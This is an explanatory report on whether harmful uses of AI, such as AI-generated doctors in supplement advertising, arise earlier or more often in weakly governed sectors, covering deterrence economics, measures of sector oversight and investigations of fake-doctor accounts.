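# Weakly governed sectors and early harmful uses of AI

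## What the claim says and why it might be true

A weakly governed sector is an industry that lacks one or more of the main forms of oversight for a given use of a technology, or where the authorities seldom enforce them. Oversight here means everything that holds a firm accountable for harm: rules, approval before sale, inspection, penalties, lawsuits, and checks by intermediaries such as banks and advertising platforms. Dietary supplements, cryptocurrency, payday lending and gambling are common candidates, although the strength of their oversight varies by country and product. The concentration claim is that harmful uses of artificial intelligence (AI) occur earlier, or at a higher rate, where oversight is weaker. If it is correct, regulators and researchers can look for harmful uses in weakly governed sectors first.

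Advertising is one example. Anyone can now make a video of a presenter who does not exist, using Google's Veo 3 to generate the footage, HeyGen to create a talking figure and ElevenLabs to produce the voice. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* describes a creator who used all three to sell a supplement for a brand called Rosabella. He copied the script from another account and had an AI-generated woman deliver it on a stage. The video drew 1.3 million views on TikTok, and the creator, who earned commission on sales, said he made $67,420. A competitor's lawsuit alleges that other videos for the brand featured AI-generated doctors. Ambrosia Brands, the company behind Rosabella, replied in court that the suit contains no facts showing that the company induced or contributed to what the creators did.

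If the maker of a prescription drug bought the same tools, its advertisements in the United States would have to give information on side effects, contraindications and effectiveness, and balance benefits and risks fairly. The company would also have to file a copy of each advertisement with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it first appeared, according to *OPDP Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, from the FDA office that oversees drug promotion. The agency does not normally approve advertisements in advance, but it knows from the filing whose they are. It also acts on much smaller faults than an invented doctor. RAPS's *FDA hands Arcutis an untitled letter for Good Morning America segment* describes a case in which a real spokesperson, the Olympic athlete Simone Biles, talked on television about her use of a drug and its benefits without mentioning its risks. A supplement seller,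 by contrast, needs no approval before sale, and the agency often does not know that a new product is on the market, as FDA's *Questions and Answers on Dietary Supplements* explains.

This difference comes from the sector's older rules, which change what AI tools are worth, and not from any rule about AI. Speakers quoted in *Experts offer tips for using AI for drug advertising and promotion* (Eglovitch, 2026) said the FDA has issued no guidance on AI in drug advertising; one of them had worked at the agency for 17 years. Drug marketers do use the technology, and another speaker assembles advertising copy with generative tools. But Schulman and Karlsen, who work at an agency that serves drug companies, report in *AI‑Enabled Human Representation in Pharmaceutical Marketing* that client contracts often settle whether AI-made people may appear at all. Retailers cut production costs by 50 to 70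 percent when they replace photo shoots with AI images, whereas in drug marketing the review process limits the saving.

The contrast illustrates the concentration claim but does not test it, since drug makers and supplement sellers differ in much besides oversight.

### Four claims in one

The claim that AI causes harm where oversight is weak could mean any of four things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

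The claim may be about timing: a harmful use appears in thinly overseen sectors before it appears elsewhere. To support this, researchers would need to know when the same use first appeared in several sectors, having searched each one equally carefully. Most of the available dates come from press coverage. Science Feedback (2026), a fact-checking organisation, traces reports of AI-generated doctors back to March 2025, when *Rolling Stone* wrote about videos selling unproven supplements. In August, CBS News reported on deepfakes of doctors on TikTok. A deepfake is AI-made video, image or audio that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not, so the term does not cover invented doctors. These dates show when journalists noticed the practice, and they come with no comparison to another industry.

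A claim about rate, by contrast, is that the harmful use is more frequent relative to the size of the sector, whenever it began. EMARKETER's *AI doctor fakes and phony wellness influencers fuel health scam ads* summarises a *New York Times* investigation that found hundreds of advertisements with AI-generated doctors and fake wellness influencers. Turning that count into a rate requires a denominator. If one sector uses AI twice as much as another, it will show twice the harm even when each use is no more dangerous. The same sectors could easily rank in different orders depending on whether harm is measured per firm, per customer or per AI system.

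The causal claim is that weak oversight produces the harm, so stronger oversight would reduce it. Establishing this requires a case in which oversight changed and little else did, or a comparison of similar products subject to different legal requirements. A comparison of sectors cannot establish it, however large the difference in harm.

The final claim is that harms in weakly governed sectors predict later harms in other sectors, which would make weakly governed sectors worth watching for early warning. Testing this requires counting both the harms that later appeared elsewhere in recognisable form and those that never spread. If the harms that never spread are left out, any sector with enough harms will seem to predict what happens in others.

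The concentration claim is only about the timing and rate of harmful uses. A sector may come first simply because its firms adopt new tools quickly, regardless of oversight. The causal and predictive claims are also in tension. If thin oversight is what allows the harm, then a closely overseen bank or hospital should stay largely free of it, and harm in the supplement market would be little help in predicting harm in either. Both claims can hold only if something spreads the harm to the closely overseen sector, such as a fall in the tool's cost or a decline in that sector's oversight.

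### The parts of oversight

Some oversight works before harm occurs and some after. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, places licensing and pre-release testing in the first group, and incident reporting and duties to take content down in the second. Lawsuits belong to both, since the prospect of paying damages makes a firm more careful beforehand.

A sector can be well governed in one part and weakly governed in another. Prescription drugs need approval before sale, yet the penalties for a misleading advertisement are mild. The FDA's letters about such advertisements carry no fine, though the company bears the cost of changing or withdrawing the advertisement, according to EMARKETER's *Pharma TV ads face rising FDA enforcement* (2026). From 2014 until 2025 the agency never sent more than 11 of these letters in a year. It sent five in 2024, then more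 than 60 at once on September 9, 2025, according to Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2026). The pace has since settled at a higher level than before. Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026) lists ten letters for the second quarter of 2026, to firms including Pfizer and Bayer. The basic duty not to mislead was the same throughout. If drug makers avoided using fake doctors in 2024, enforcement is unlikely to be the whole reason, since the FDA sent only five letters that year and none carried a fine.

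Lawsuits make up for some of the gaps in regulation, but only for people able to bring them. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that a system that relies on lawsuits tends to fail people who cannot afford a lawyer, and groups whose members each lose too little to justify a case. For example, a buyer who has lost the price of a bottle of pills has little reason to sue. The plaintiff in the Rosabella case was Humann, which sells competing beetroot products.

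Other checks come from private bodies. A gatekeeper is a firm that others depend on to reach customers, such as an advertising platform, app store, payment company or AI model provider. It can refuse a seller without waiting for a court. Industries also police themselves to some extent. MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026) quotes a vice president of the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulator, as saying that an avatar "by its very nature cannot have used a product". An AI-made testimonial is therefore a problem even if every statement about the product is true.

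Where these parts fail, they leave a regulatory gap, which is a harmful use that no rule covers, or that a rule covers but nobody enforces. The two kinds of gap look alike to a victim but need different remedies. Insurance has a gap of the first kind, though most people would consider it closely regulated. Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera (2025) point out in *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?* that neither federal nor state law in the United States requires insurers to test their AI models for accuracy. Other countries also have patchy rules for AI in particular industries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) records none in two of the sectors it tracks. It is therefore safer to judge oversight use by use than for a sector as a whole.

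Supplements show the other failure. If a firm sells a supplement as a cure for a disease, US law already treats it as a drug and forbids selling it that way. Fraud is also illegal with or without AI, and Brennen and colleagues find that broad, technology-neutral laws against deceptive trade practices plausibly cover much AI misconduct. But these laws are seldom enforced until someone has been harmed.

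Curl and Rozenshtein argue that whether a rule works in practice depends on whether anyone can observe compliance, whether an agency has the authority, expertise and budget to act, and whether the consequences are enough to deter violations. They add that an unenforceable rule may be worse than none, because it burdens the firms that comply while others ignore it.

### Kinds of AI

Three kinds of AI system recur in these sectors. Predictive models use data about a person to produce a score, such as the chance that a borrower will repay. Brennen and colleagues describe their use in mortgage underwriting, credit card approval, insurance pricing and the screening of tenants and job applicants. The inputs can be as ordinary as an email domain or the hour at which someone shops. Generative models produce text, images, video or speech, and models of this kind produced the supplement videos. Agents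 pursue a goal through a series of actions, such as writing and running code, with little human supervision. Responsibility for harm is less settled for agents, and Curl and Rozenshtein list autonomous systems among the actors that courts can hardly reach.

Some kinds of harm are easier for outsiders to see than others. A journalist can save a copy of an advertisement with a fake doctor in it, but a borrower doesn't see the score that raises the price of a loan. Records of AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, will therefore tend to overrepresent fake media relative to predictive scoring. This makes sectors that advertise heavily look worse than sectors that score customers out of public view.

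### The deterrence argument

The main reason to expect concentration comes from the economics of crime. In its simplest form, a firm deploys a harmful use of AI when

G > C + p × F

where G is the gain over the firm's next best option, C the cost of complying with whatever rules apply, p the chance of a penalty and F the size of that penalty. Thin oversight lowers C, p or F, and so more harmful uses become worth deploying.

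The figures below are invented. They describe one campaign of AI-made testimonials in two sectors, with the same gain and penalty in each.

| Invented figures | Closely overseen sector | Thinly overseen sector |
|---|---|---|
| Gain (G) | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Compliance cost (C) | $120,000 | $5,000 |
| Chance of penalty (p) | 30% | 2% |
| Penalty (F) | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| C + p × F | $720,000 | $45,000 |
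| Gain minus total cost | −$220,000 | +$455,000 |

The firm in the closely overseen sector drops the campaign, and the other firm runs it. To deter the second firm, the regulator would have to raise the chance of a penalty from 2 percent to about 25 percent, or keep the chance at 2 percent and raise the penalty to nearly $25 million. The larger penalty may be impossible to collect. A seller with only $100,000 cannot lose more than that in fines, and in this example it would still profit even if punishment were certain.

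The economist Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, gave this reasoning its modern form, though eighteenth-century writers such as Cesare Beccaria had thought about crime in similar terms. Becker meant "crime" broadly enough to include tax evasion and other white-collar violations. People become offenders, on this account, because their benefits and costs differ from other people's and not because their basic motives do. The expected utility of an offence is

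EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, f the money equivalent of the punishment and U the value that the person places on a given income. A person offends when this exceeds the utility of the best alternative. For someone who is indifferent to risk, U(Y) is simply Y, and the expression reduces to Y − p × f. Adding a compliance cost then gives the firm's rule above.

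The model also bears on whether regulators should catch more offenders or punish them harder. For a firm indifferent to risk, the two are equivalent because only the product p × F matters. Becker showed that raising the chance of conviction deters more than raising the punishment by the same percentage only if offenders prefer risk. He cited estimates for seven felonies in the United States in which the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. Curl and Rozenshtein, drawing on more recent criminology, say that the certainty of punishment matters far more than its severity, and they conclude that money spent on detection may do more than higher statutory penalties. This evidence concerns crime in general, so applying it to companies choosing software is a reasonable extrapolation rather than a direct finding.

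Deterrence can concentrate harmful uses of AI in weakly governed sectors in two ways. Firms already in such a sector may use AI more harmfully than they otherwise would, or people with a harmful use in mind may choose that sector. The second is a form of regulatory arbitrage, which means moving or relabelling an activity so that lighter rules apply. The term usually refers to countries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites OpenAI's warning that regulatory arbitrage would drive AI development to jurisdictions with minimal oversight, though the paper is critical of this argument. The argument applies to sectors only if sellers can switch products easily, which a drug company cannot do. The people behind the Rosabella videos were able to switch. Mallory DeMille, who studies the wellness industry, told 404 Media that they were former dropshippers (resellers who never hold stock) who "could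 have chosen anything to sell" and picked a market with very little oversight.

### Lawful firms and criminals

The formula's main weakness is that it treats every seller alike. A law-abiding firm will often pay to comply with a rule even when breaking it carries almost no risk of punishment. In Chile, the national consumer agency issued only a non-binding recommendation on AI transparency, which industry at first resisted. According to an expert interviewed for *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, chatbots on the country's commercial sites now identify themselves as AI. Becker's model can account for this because it includes a person's willingness to break the law as a separate variable.

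Criminals don't pay the compliance cost, so for them the condition is only G > p × F, and a new rule without enforcement changes nothing. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Doctors Impersonated, Patients Misled* reports on a physician named Lu, whose patients kept bringing in products they had bought from fraudulent advertisements. Press conferences and police reports did not stop the sales. The same product often appeared on many fake shopping sites, each with a different deepfake video. Taiwan already had a rule against this, but the sellers did not face a serious chance of getting caught.

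Many sellers fall between these types. The creator of the Rosabella video put "feels illegal" in the title of another video, about his profits from AI influencers, and it remains unclear whether the practice is illegal. The distinction still matters for interpreting the evidence, because stricter rules would help only where rules are lacking. A sector full of harmful but lawful scoring may have no rule to enforce. A sector full of AI-assisted fraud may already have adequate rules but police who cannot reach the fraudsters, and stricter rules there could do damage by raising costs only for honest sellers.

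### Rival explanations

Weakly governed sectors have other things in common besides thin oversight, and high margins are an obvious alternative explanation. If the gain in the closely overseen sector above were $1,000,000 instead of $500,000, the firm there would also deploy, with $280,000 to spare and no change in oversight. DeMille credits weak regulation, but the supplement seller himself pointed to profit, telling his viewers that elderly health was "an extremely profitable niche", with high demand and scripts that are easy to write. Neither statement is strong evidence, because DeMille's is an observer's judgement and the seller's is part of a sales pitch.

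He also matched his AI presenters to the age of the buyers, which suggests a second explanation, that the harm occurs because the customers are vulnerable. The *New York Times* investigation found advertisements aimed at older women and at people with health conditions. Someone who is ill, in debt or unable to stop gambling is easier to exploit under any set of rules. If vulnerability drives the harm, the same customers should also be harmed in better-governed markets such as banking.

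Selling only online may also matter. A seller with no shop relies on video to present its products, so cheap video is worth more to it than to a pharmacy. An online clothing seller would have the same incentive. Detailed behavioural data may matter in a similar way for predictive models. A gambling site records every bet and an online lender records every missed payment, so both can build models that a corner shop could not. Large banks and insurers hold similarly detailed data under closer oversight, so they are a useful comparison.

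Some firms have no reputation to lose. A public letter can damage the reputations of Pfizer and Bayer, even without a fine. Which?'s *Deepfake doctors used to peddle weight-loss patches* traced advertisements with fake doctors to a newly created website. Fraudsters often register a new site for each scheme, which lets them abandon one name and start again under another.

Some of these explanations overlap with oversight. Selling online under a new name lowers the chance of a penalty, so part of its effect comes from weaker deterrence. Oversight can also affect which firms are in the market. A licence requirement keeps out anonymous sellers, and a long approval process leaves only firms with a lot invested in their reputations. A study that compared only firms of equal reputation would then remove part of the effect it set out to measure.

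## How to measure the oversight of a sector

Testing the concentration claim requires a measure of oversight that does not depend on how much harm a sector produces. If researchers call a sector weakly governed because it keeps producing scandals, the claim becomes true by definition. Researchers could instead count the rules that apply to a sector. This is easy to do and to repeat, but the result depends heavily on which rules they count.

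*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) made such a count for AI in the United States. It compared 684 federal documents with expert ratings of how vulnerable 14 sectors are to 24 risks from AI. It was designed to find where federal attention and expert concern diverge, so its method needs some changes before it can help test the concentration claim.

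### Breadth and depth

The documents come from AGORA, an archive of laws, regulations and standards that deal directly with AI. Each document's last major activity, such as a proposal or an enactment, took place between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. The sectors follow the North American Industry Classification System, the official scheme for sorting businesses by what they do. The risks come from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, which sorts more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 groups.

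A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored every document on each sector and each risk. A score of 1 means no mention, and 2 means a mention of no more than a few sentences. A sector gets a 3 if the document explicitly describes governance measures, controls or obligations for it, which usually takes several sentences. Breadth is the share of the 684 documents that mention a sector. Depth is the share of those mentions that score 3.

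| Sector | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents that treat it in detail | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 415 | 60.7% | 282 | 68.0% |
| Public administration | 392 | 57.3% | 269 | 68.6% |
| Health care and social assistance | 170 | 24.9% | 67 | 39.4% |
| Agriculture, mining, construction and manufacturing | 169 | 24.7% | 51 | 30.2% |
| Finance and insurance | 93 | 13.6% | 36 | 38.7% |
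| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 47 | 6.9% | 12 | 25.5% |

Gambling belongs to the last of these classes, and payday lending to finance and insurance.

### The expert ratings

The vulnerability ratings in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) come from a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and then revise their answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, with 272 experts from 37 countries. They rated each sector from 1 ("not at all vulnerable") to 5 ("extremely vulnerable"). Experts gave ratings only for risks they knew about, and 93 said they had expertise in fraud.

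Finance had a median rating of 5 for 17 of the 24 risks. Arts, entertainment and recreation mostly received a 2 or 3, which Saeri and colleagues link to its lower use of AI. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the survey and reviewed its design but, according to the paper, did not influence the data or analysis.

The ratings concern harm that a sector might suffer rather than harm that its firms might do. A bank is vulnerable to a fraudster who clones a customer's voice. When a casino uses a model to find the customers who lose most, the customers are vulnerable rather than the casino, and the sector's rating may not reflect them. The two kinds of harm overlap for fraud, but with scoring and targeting, firms can harm their customers without the sector suffering any harm.

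### The attention-divergence score

To combine the count with the ratings, Hung and colleagues calculate an attention divergence (AD) for every pair of a risk and a sector:

AD = (v − 1) / 4 − s

Here v is the vulnerability rating. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. The sector share, s, is the number of documents that mention both the risk and the sector, divided by the number that mention the risk. A positive result means the sector gets less attention than expected from its rating.

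Take finance and fraud. Of the 684 documents, 160 mention fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and 20 percent of those, or about 32, also mention finance. The median vulnerability rating is 5. Using the median for ease,

AD = (5 − 1) / 4 − 0.20 = 1 − 0.20 = 0.80

This does not mean that 80 percent of the necessary rules are missing. The score would fall to zero only if every federal document that mentions fraud also mentioned finance, which would not be sensible. Ratings and shares are also different kinds of quantity, so Hung and colleagues use the scores only to rank sectors.

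A sector's score is the root mean square of its 24 divergences, which is the square root of the average of their squares. This gives more weight to large gaps. If a sector had only two risks, divergences of 0.5 and 0.5 would give a score of 0.50, while divergences of 0.2 and 0.8, which have the same average, would give 0.58. Squaring also removes minus signs, so a sector with far more attention than its ratings suggest would get a high score too.

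Finance has the largest divergence of the 14 sectors. A second version of the score takes depth into account by replacing s with

√(s × (0.1 + 0.9 × D))

where D is the depth for that pair of risk and sector. If finance's overall depth of 0.387 is a fair guide to its depth on fraud, this comes to about 0.30, and the gap narrows from 0.80 to 0.70. Few documents on fraud mention finance, but those that do are more detailed than the low share would suggest. Finance and health care have the largest gaps on this version.

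Arts, entertainment and recreation, the class that includes gambling, has about half as many mentions as finance and a third as many detailed treatments, so its oversight is thinner in breadth and depth. However, its divergence is smaller because experts rated it as less vulnerable, so finance has thinner oversight by that measure.

Breadth and depth are better measures than the divergence score for testing the concentration claim, because the divergence score already includes an estimate of how exposed a sector is to harm. If researchers compared that score with recorded harm, they could find a strong link even if oversight made no difference. The analysis should include vulnerability as a separate variable, alongside other rival explanations such as profit margins.

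### What the count leaves out

The largest omission is general law. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* explains that AGORA, which the observatory maintains, excludes laws of general application such as securities regulation, civil rights law and the law of torts. For example, AGORA excludes the Civil Rights Act of 1964 but would include guidance that applied the Act to discriminatory AI. The exclusion is practical, because the list of older laws that might bear on AI has no obvious end, but it means that the securities laws against defrauding investors don't count toward finance's total.

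Finance is among the most regulated sectors in the country by a count of all federal rules, even though it appears the most neglected in AI documents. *RegData* is a database that counts binding words, such as "must" and "shall", in the Code of Federal Regulations and assigns them to industries. QuantGov's *FRASE Intro 2021* (2021) uses these data for 2017 and ranks lending and related activities third among all industries, with 64,249 restrictions, and securities and other investments ninth, with 39,155. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that finance is heavily regulated and say that a high divergence does not show that oversight is insufficient. They still think the gap deserves attention, because general rules may not fully deal with problems such as opaque decisions and manipulation by algorithms. That is plausible, but counting documents cannot show whether general rules are enough to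 deal with these problems.

AGORA also contains proposals, and a simple count gives a bill that never passed the same weight as a law in force, and a narrow provision the same weight as a major executive order. The archive splits large laws, including the annual defence authorisation act, into several documents, which probably raises the total for national security. Many documents concern the government's own use of AI and place no duty on private firms. The archive records whether each document is proposed, enacted or defunct and whether it mainly applies to government or to the private sector, so a researcher could exclude bills that are not in force and documents that mainly apply to government.

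State law would still be missing, because Hung and colleagues covered only federal documents. This gap matters a great deal for payday lending and gambling, since states license most lenders and casinos in the United States.

The classification is another source of error. According to CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that took part in the project, the researchers chose the language model after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to find coverage where there is only general language about governance, and a full validation study is still under way. Such errors barely affect the large differences in the table, but they can noticeably change figures based on few documents. If four of the 12 detailed documents on arts, entertainment and recreation turned out to be brief mentions, the sector's depth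 would fall from 25.5 to 17 percent.

An appendix table in Hung and colleagues swaps the definition of fraud with that of cyberattacks and weapons. The 20 percent in the worked example stands if this is only a printing error, but it may belong to the other risk if the model used the swapped definitions.

### Sectors hidden inside larger ones

A more basic problem is that the classes are too broad. Saeri and colleagues showed their experts a definition of finance that lists banks, credit unions, insurers, investment firms and payment processors, but not payday lenders or crypto exchanges, so the experts were probably thinking of banks. Casinos share a class with museums, theatres and fitness centres. Supplement makers fall under manufacturing, with farms, mines and building firms, while the shops that sell supplements fall under trade.

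Narrower industry classes help less than one might expect. The Mercatus Center used RegData to list the ten most regulated industries of 2014, and the list included lenders that take no deposits, a class that covers payday lenders but also mortgage and credit card companies. It also included pharmaceutical and medicine manufacturing, and the official classification puts makers of vitamin preparations in the same class as makers of prescription drugs. By this count, payday lenders and vitamin makers, two of the usual examples of weakly governed sectors, belong to the most heavily regulated industries in the United States. The totals do not show which firms in a class the rules apply to, or whether anyone enforces them.

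### A scorecard with six items

A better measure would start from a single use of AI in one country, such as AI-made testimonials for supplements in the United States, and ask what consequences a firm would face if it caused harm. Saeri and colleagues observe that in other safety-critical industries, mandatory standards, enforcement and liability help connect the people who bear a risk with those responsible for it. The scorecard below breaks these down into six items that a researcher can look up and score from 0 (thin) to 2 (strong). The cut-offs are judgements that nobody has validated.

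| Item | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | The firm can start without telling any authority | The firm must register, hold a licence or file a notice | An authority must approve the product or use first |
| Duty to report harm | No duty | The duty covers only the gravest harms, or only some firms | All firms must report defined harms by a deadline |
| Inspectors per firm | Fewer than 1 per 1,000 firms | 1 to 10 per 1,000 firms | More than 10 per 1,000 firms |
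| Penalties relative to revenue | Less than 1% of a year's revenue | 1% to 10% | More than 10% |
| Right to sue | Customers cannot sue, or must accept private arbitration | Customers can sue one by one for their own losses | Customers can sue as a group, or claim a fixed sum without proving loss |
| AI-specific rules | None in force for this use | Official guidance, or a binding duty only to disclose the AI | Binding duties to test or control the AI, with a named enforcer |

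Scores apply to each use rather than to the product as a whole. In the United States, a prescription drug would score 2 for approval, but an advertisement for it would score only 1. If the FDA responded to a misleading advertisement only with a letter and no fine, the score for penalties would be 0.

The third item is the number of full-time inspectors and investigators who cover the use, divided by the number of active firms. If one inspector can complete 20 inspections a year, each firm could expect a visit every 50 years with one inspector per 1,000 firms, and every five years with ten. In a market of anonymous websites, the number of firms may be unknown. The right entry is then a blank rather than a 0, and the reason for the blank is useful information.

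Penalties should be measured as the median amount that firms actually paid over the past five years, divided by those firms' annual revenue. Legal maximums can be misleading because courts may seldom impose them. If no firm has paid anything, the legal maximum should be used instead and the score marked as uncertain, since an absence of cases can result from good behaviour or from a regulator that does not investigate. The amount a firm earned from the harmful practice itself is a better denominator than total revenue, where accounts show it.

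A sector can get the top score for the right to sue only if customers can sue as a group or recover a fixed sum, because a small loss seldom justifies a lawsuit by one customer. The score for AI-specific rules should count only measures that are in force and bind private firms, so a bill scores zero.

The six scores add up to a total between 0 and 12, but very different sectors can have the same total. A sector with three 2s and three 0s scores 6, as does one with a 1 on every item. Some items also depend on each other. As the deterrence formula implies, a huge penalty deters little if there are no inspectors to discover the offence. Researchers should therefore publish all six scores. They should also leave out one item at a time, and not treat the ranking of sectors as firm if the order changes.

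Ideally, two people who have not seen the harm figures would independently score the oversight of each use and then compare results. They first need evidence on the rules and their enforcement, so they cannot yet score supplements, crypto, payday lending or gambling. They should also note what gatekeepers such as advertising platforms do, although a platform's policy may change overnight and no public body has to explain the change.

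A duty to report harm is a form of oversight, but it also increases the number of harms on record. A hospital that must report every serious error will look more dangerous than a supplement seller that reports nothing. Leaving the reporting duty out of the oversight total would still leave the hospital's reports in the harm data, so it is better to measure harm the same way in every sector, for example by asking random samples of customers.

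## Supplements: AI-made doctors selling unreviewed products

Most US law on supplements comes from the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994. The act, as summarised by the FDA, defines a dietary supplement as a product that people swallow and that contains an ingredient such as a vitamin, mineral, herb or live microbe. Creams and injections are therefore not supplements, even if their sellers call them that. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Dietary Supplements*, Congress wanted the FDA to be able to act against unsafe products without slowing the sale of safe ones.

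### From the factory to the advertisement

A company that launches a supplement decides whether the product is safe. Its factory must register with the FDA and follow the agency's manufacturing rules, but the product needs no approval. If a supplement contains an ingredient that was not on the market before October 15, 1994, the company must send the FDA safety evidence 75 days before selling it, according to the trade publisher New Hope Network (2009). The FDA is responsible for proving that a product is dangerous.

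The company may also claim on the label that the product supports, for example, energy or immunity. If it does, it must add a disclaimer in bold type that the FDA has not evaluated the claim and that the product is not meant to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent any disease. The 1994 Act sets the wording, which FDA's *Letter to the Dietary Supplement Industry on the DSHEA Disclaimer* (2025) quotes. The FDA (2025) is considering changing the rule that companies must repeat the disclaimer on every label panel that carries such a claim, and it does not intend to enforce the rule in the meantime.

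Supplement advertising falls mainly to a different agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the general ban on deceptive advertising. Advertisers must have evidence for a health claim before they publish it, but they don't have to show the evidence to anyone unless the FTC asks. In 2024 the FTC also adopted a rule against testimonials from customers who do not exist. For prescription drugs, the FDA oversees both the product and the advertising. Unlike drug makers, supplement companies do not have to file their advertisements with either agency.

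The European Union regulates health claims about supplements more strictly than the supplements themselves. A supplement needs no EU approval, but under a 2006 regulation sellers may make only the health claims on an authorised list, which the European Commission draws up after a scientific assessment. Most claims about plant ingredients have waited years for a decision. The regulation also forbids health claims that refer to an individual doctor's recommendation, so the fake doctors' endorsements would be unlawful even if the doctors were real. Spain also bans testimonials from health professionals, and its penal code punishes people who publicly pose as doctors.

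### How a campaign reaches a buyer

The brand, the video makers and the retailer are often separate businesses. The Star's *An Amish avatar and an AI monk are pitching supplements* (2026), a syndicated *New York Times* article, describes how one brand was built. Josemaria Silvestrini, who is 28 and runs the company from Shanghai, developed a recipe based on an antioxidant found in broccoli and hired a California laboratory to help manufacture it. He used AI to design the logo, packaging and website, which saved him tens of thousands of dollars. The drink mix, Modern Antidote, sells on Amazon for just under $50 a jar. Silvestrini claims that it affects microplastics in the body and plans to run a clinical study once he can afford one, whereas a drug company would have to complete its studies before selling a drug.

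More than three dozen independent creators promote the product through what look like personal accounts. One account, with over 300,000 followers, features Melanskia, an AI-generated Amish woman who milks cows and bakes bread. Nothing on the account discloses that she is AI-generated. Timothy Caulfield, a health law researcher at the University of Alberta, told the newspaper that brands can cheaply try out many avatars until one works. A Chinese agency with 40 employees told the *New York Times* that it makes about 1,200 AI videos a day for around $10 each. At that price, the revenue from one $50 jar would pay for five videos, so a brand can afford to have most of them fail.

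Viewers reach the checkout through an advertisement, a link in the account's profile or a reply to their comment. The Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es (2026) describes Baba Matryona, an AI-made Siberian healer who offers to show viewers how to reverse high blood pressure. Her profile links to an Amazon page for a wellness powder, which carries the standard disclaimer. The disease claim is thus in the video, while the product page stays close to what the law allows.

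Other campaigns impersonate real doctors. The British fact-checkers at Full Fact found hundreds of videos that altered the faces and speech of well-known medical experts in authentic footage, according to eWeek's *AI Deepfakes of Real Doctors Flood Social Media With Health Misinformation*. Most of the videos sent viewers to a supplement brand called Wellness Nest. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* reports that one of the faked professors, a specialist in child health, appeared to recommend supplements for the menopause.

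### What investigators counted

Maldita.es' *From Doctors to Healers* (2026) covers 232 Facebook accounts and pages, in English and Spanish, that used AI to spread health content. Together they had 81.5 million followers in late August 2026. The researchers found some of the accounts in users' feeds and others among the followers of those accounts. They identified AI-made videos by visible watermarks and faults such as impossible figures and unreadable text.

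About 36 percent of the accounts posted videos with AI-made characters posing as doctors, and 37 accounts presented themselves as doctors. Twenty-nine of those 37 were in Spanish. All 29 published misinformation about illnesses, and 12 made unsupported claims about cancer, such as that coffee can stop it. The accounts sent people to other sites to buy supplements, guides and books. One supplement, promoted in both languages, cost €29.59 on Amazon.

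Maldita.es acknowledges that more such accounts exist but says its sample "does accurately reflect the broader phenomenon". The search method cannot establish that, because accounts found through other accounts tend to resemble them, and a search for visible faults misses the most convincing videos. The follower total counts a person twice if they follow two accounts, and most followers may never buy anything.

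A smaller investigation gives a better idea of how the accounts operate. Maldita.es' *AI-generated Doctors are Selling you Unauthorised Products on Instagram* (2026) tracked 25 invented doctors, whose videos had 397 million views. Sixteen of them sold products, mostly supplements. All but one of the accounts were less than a year old, and 11 had already changed their name. The account of "Dr. Marlon Campbell" first showed a lemon in a white coat, then a doctor with Asian features, and now shows a Black American. Three of the 25 had Meta's blue badge, which is supposed to mean the company has verified the person's identity. Meta later said it had taken measures against some of the accounts.

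The share of accounts that sell something varies widely. Factchequeado (2026), a fact-checking organisation that Maldita.es co-founded, reports that 82 percent of a set of Spanish-language profiles did. On TikTok, however, Science Feedback found that most of the AI-doctor accounts it identified did not openly sell anything. Several had enough followers to qualify for the platform's payments to popular creators. Rules about supplements would not affect accounts that earn their money from views.

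The *New York Times* investigation of July 2026 looked at advertisements rather than accounts. Journalists reviewed hundreds of AI-made advertisements for supplements, including one that claimed a herbal product had treated kidney disease better than medication. According to their video report, the text of which Kaur reproduces in *Your Wife Won’t Recognise You*, such advertisements would be illegal on US television but face little enforcement online. The FTC's ban on deception applies to both television and online advertisements, but a television station usually checks an advertisement before showing it, and its advertisers are easier to trace. The journalists' count can't be converted into a rate because there is no total to compare it with.

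People use faked physicians for more than selling supplements. *Classifying Physician Deepfakes* (Athni, 2026), published in September 2026 in the news section of the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, sorts these uses into categories. According to *That Medical Supplement Ad May Be A Deepfake AI Doctor* (Campbell, 2026), they include product endorsements, as well as disinformation, attracting engagement and phishing, which do not need a product. The categories are useful for coding a sample of videos, but they do not establish which use is most common.

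### Sales and injuries

There are no public figures for how much people have bought because of AI-made doctors, or for how many buyers have been harmed. Amazon and TikTok could estimate sales through their own shops but have not published any estimates. Injuries are harder to count because illness reports usually name the product but not the advertisement that sold it.

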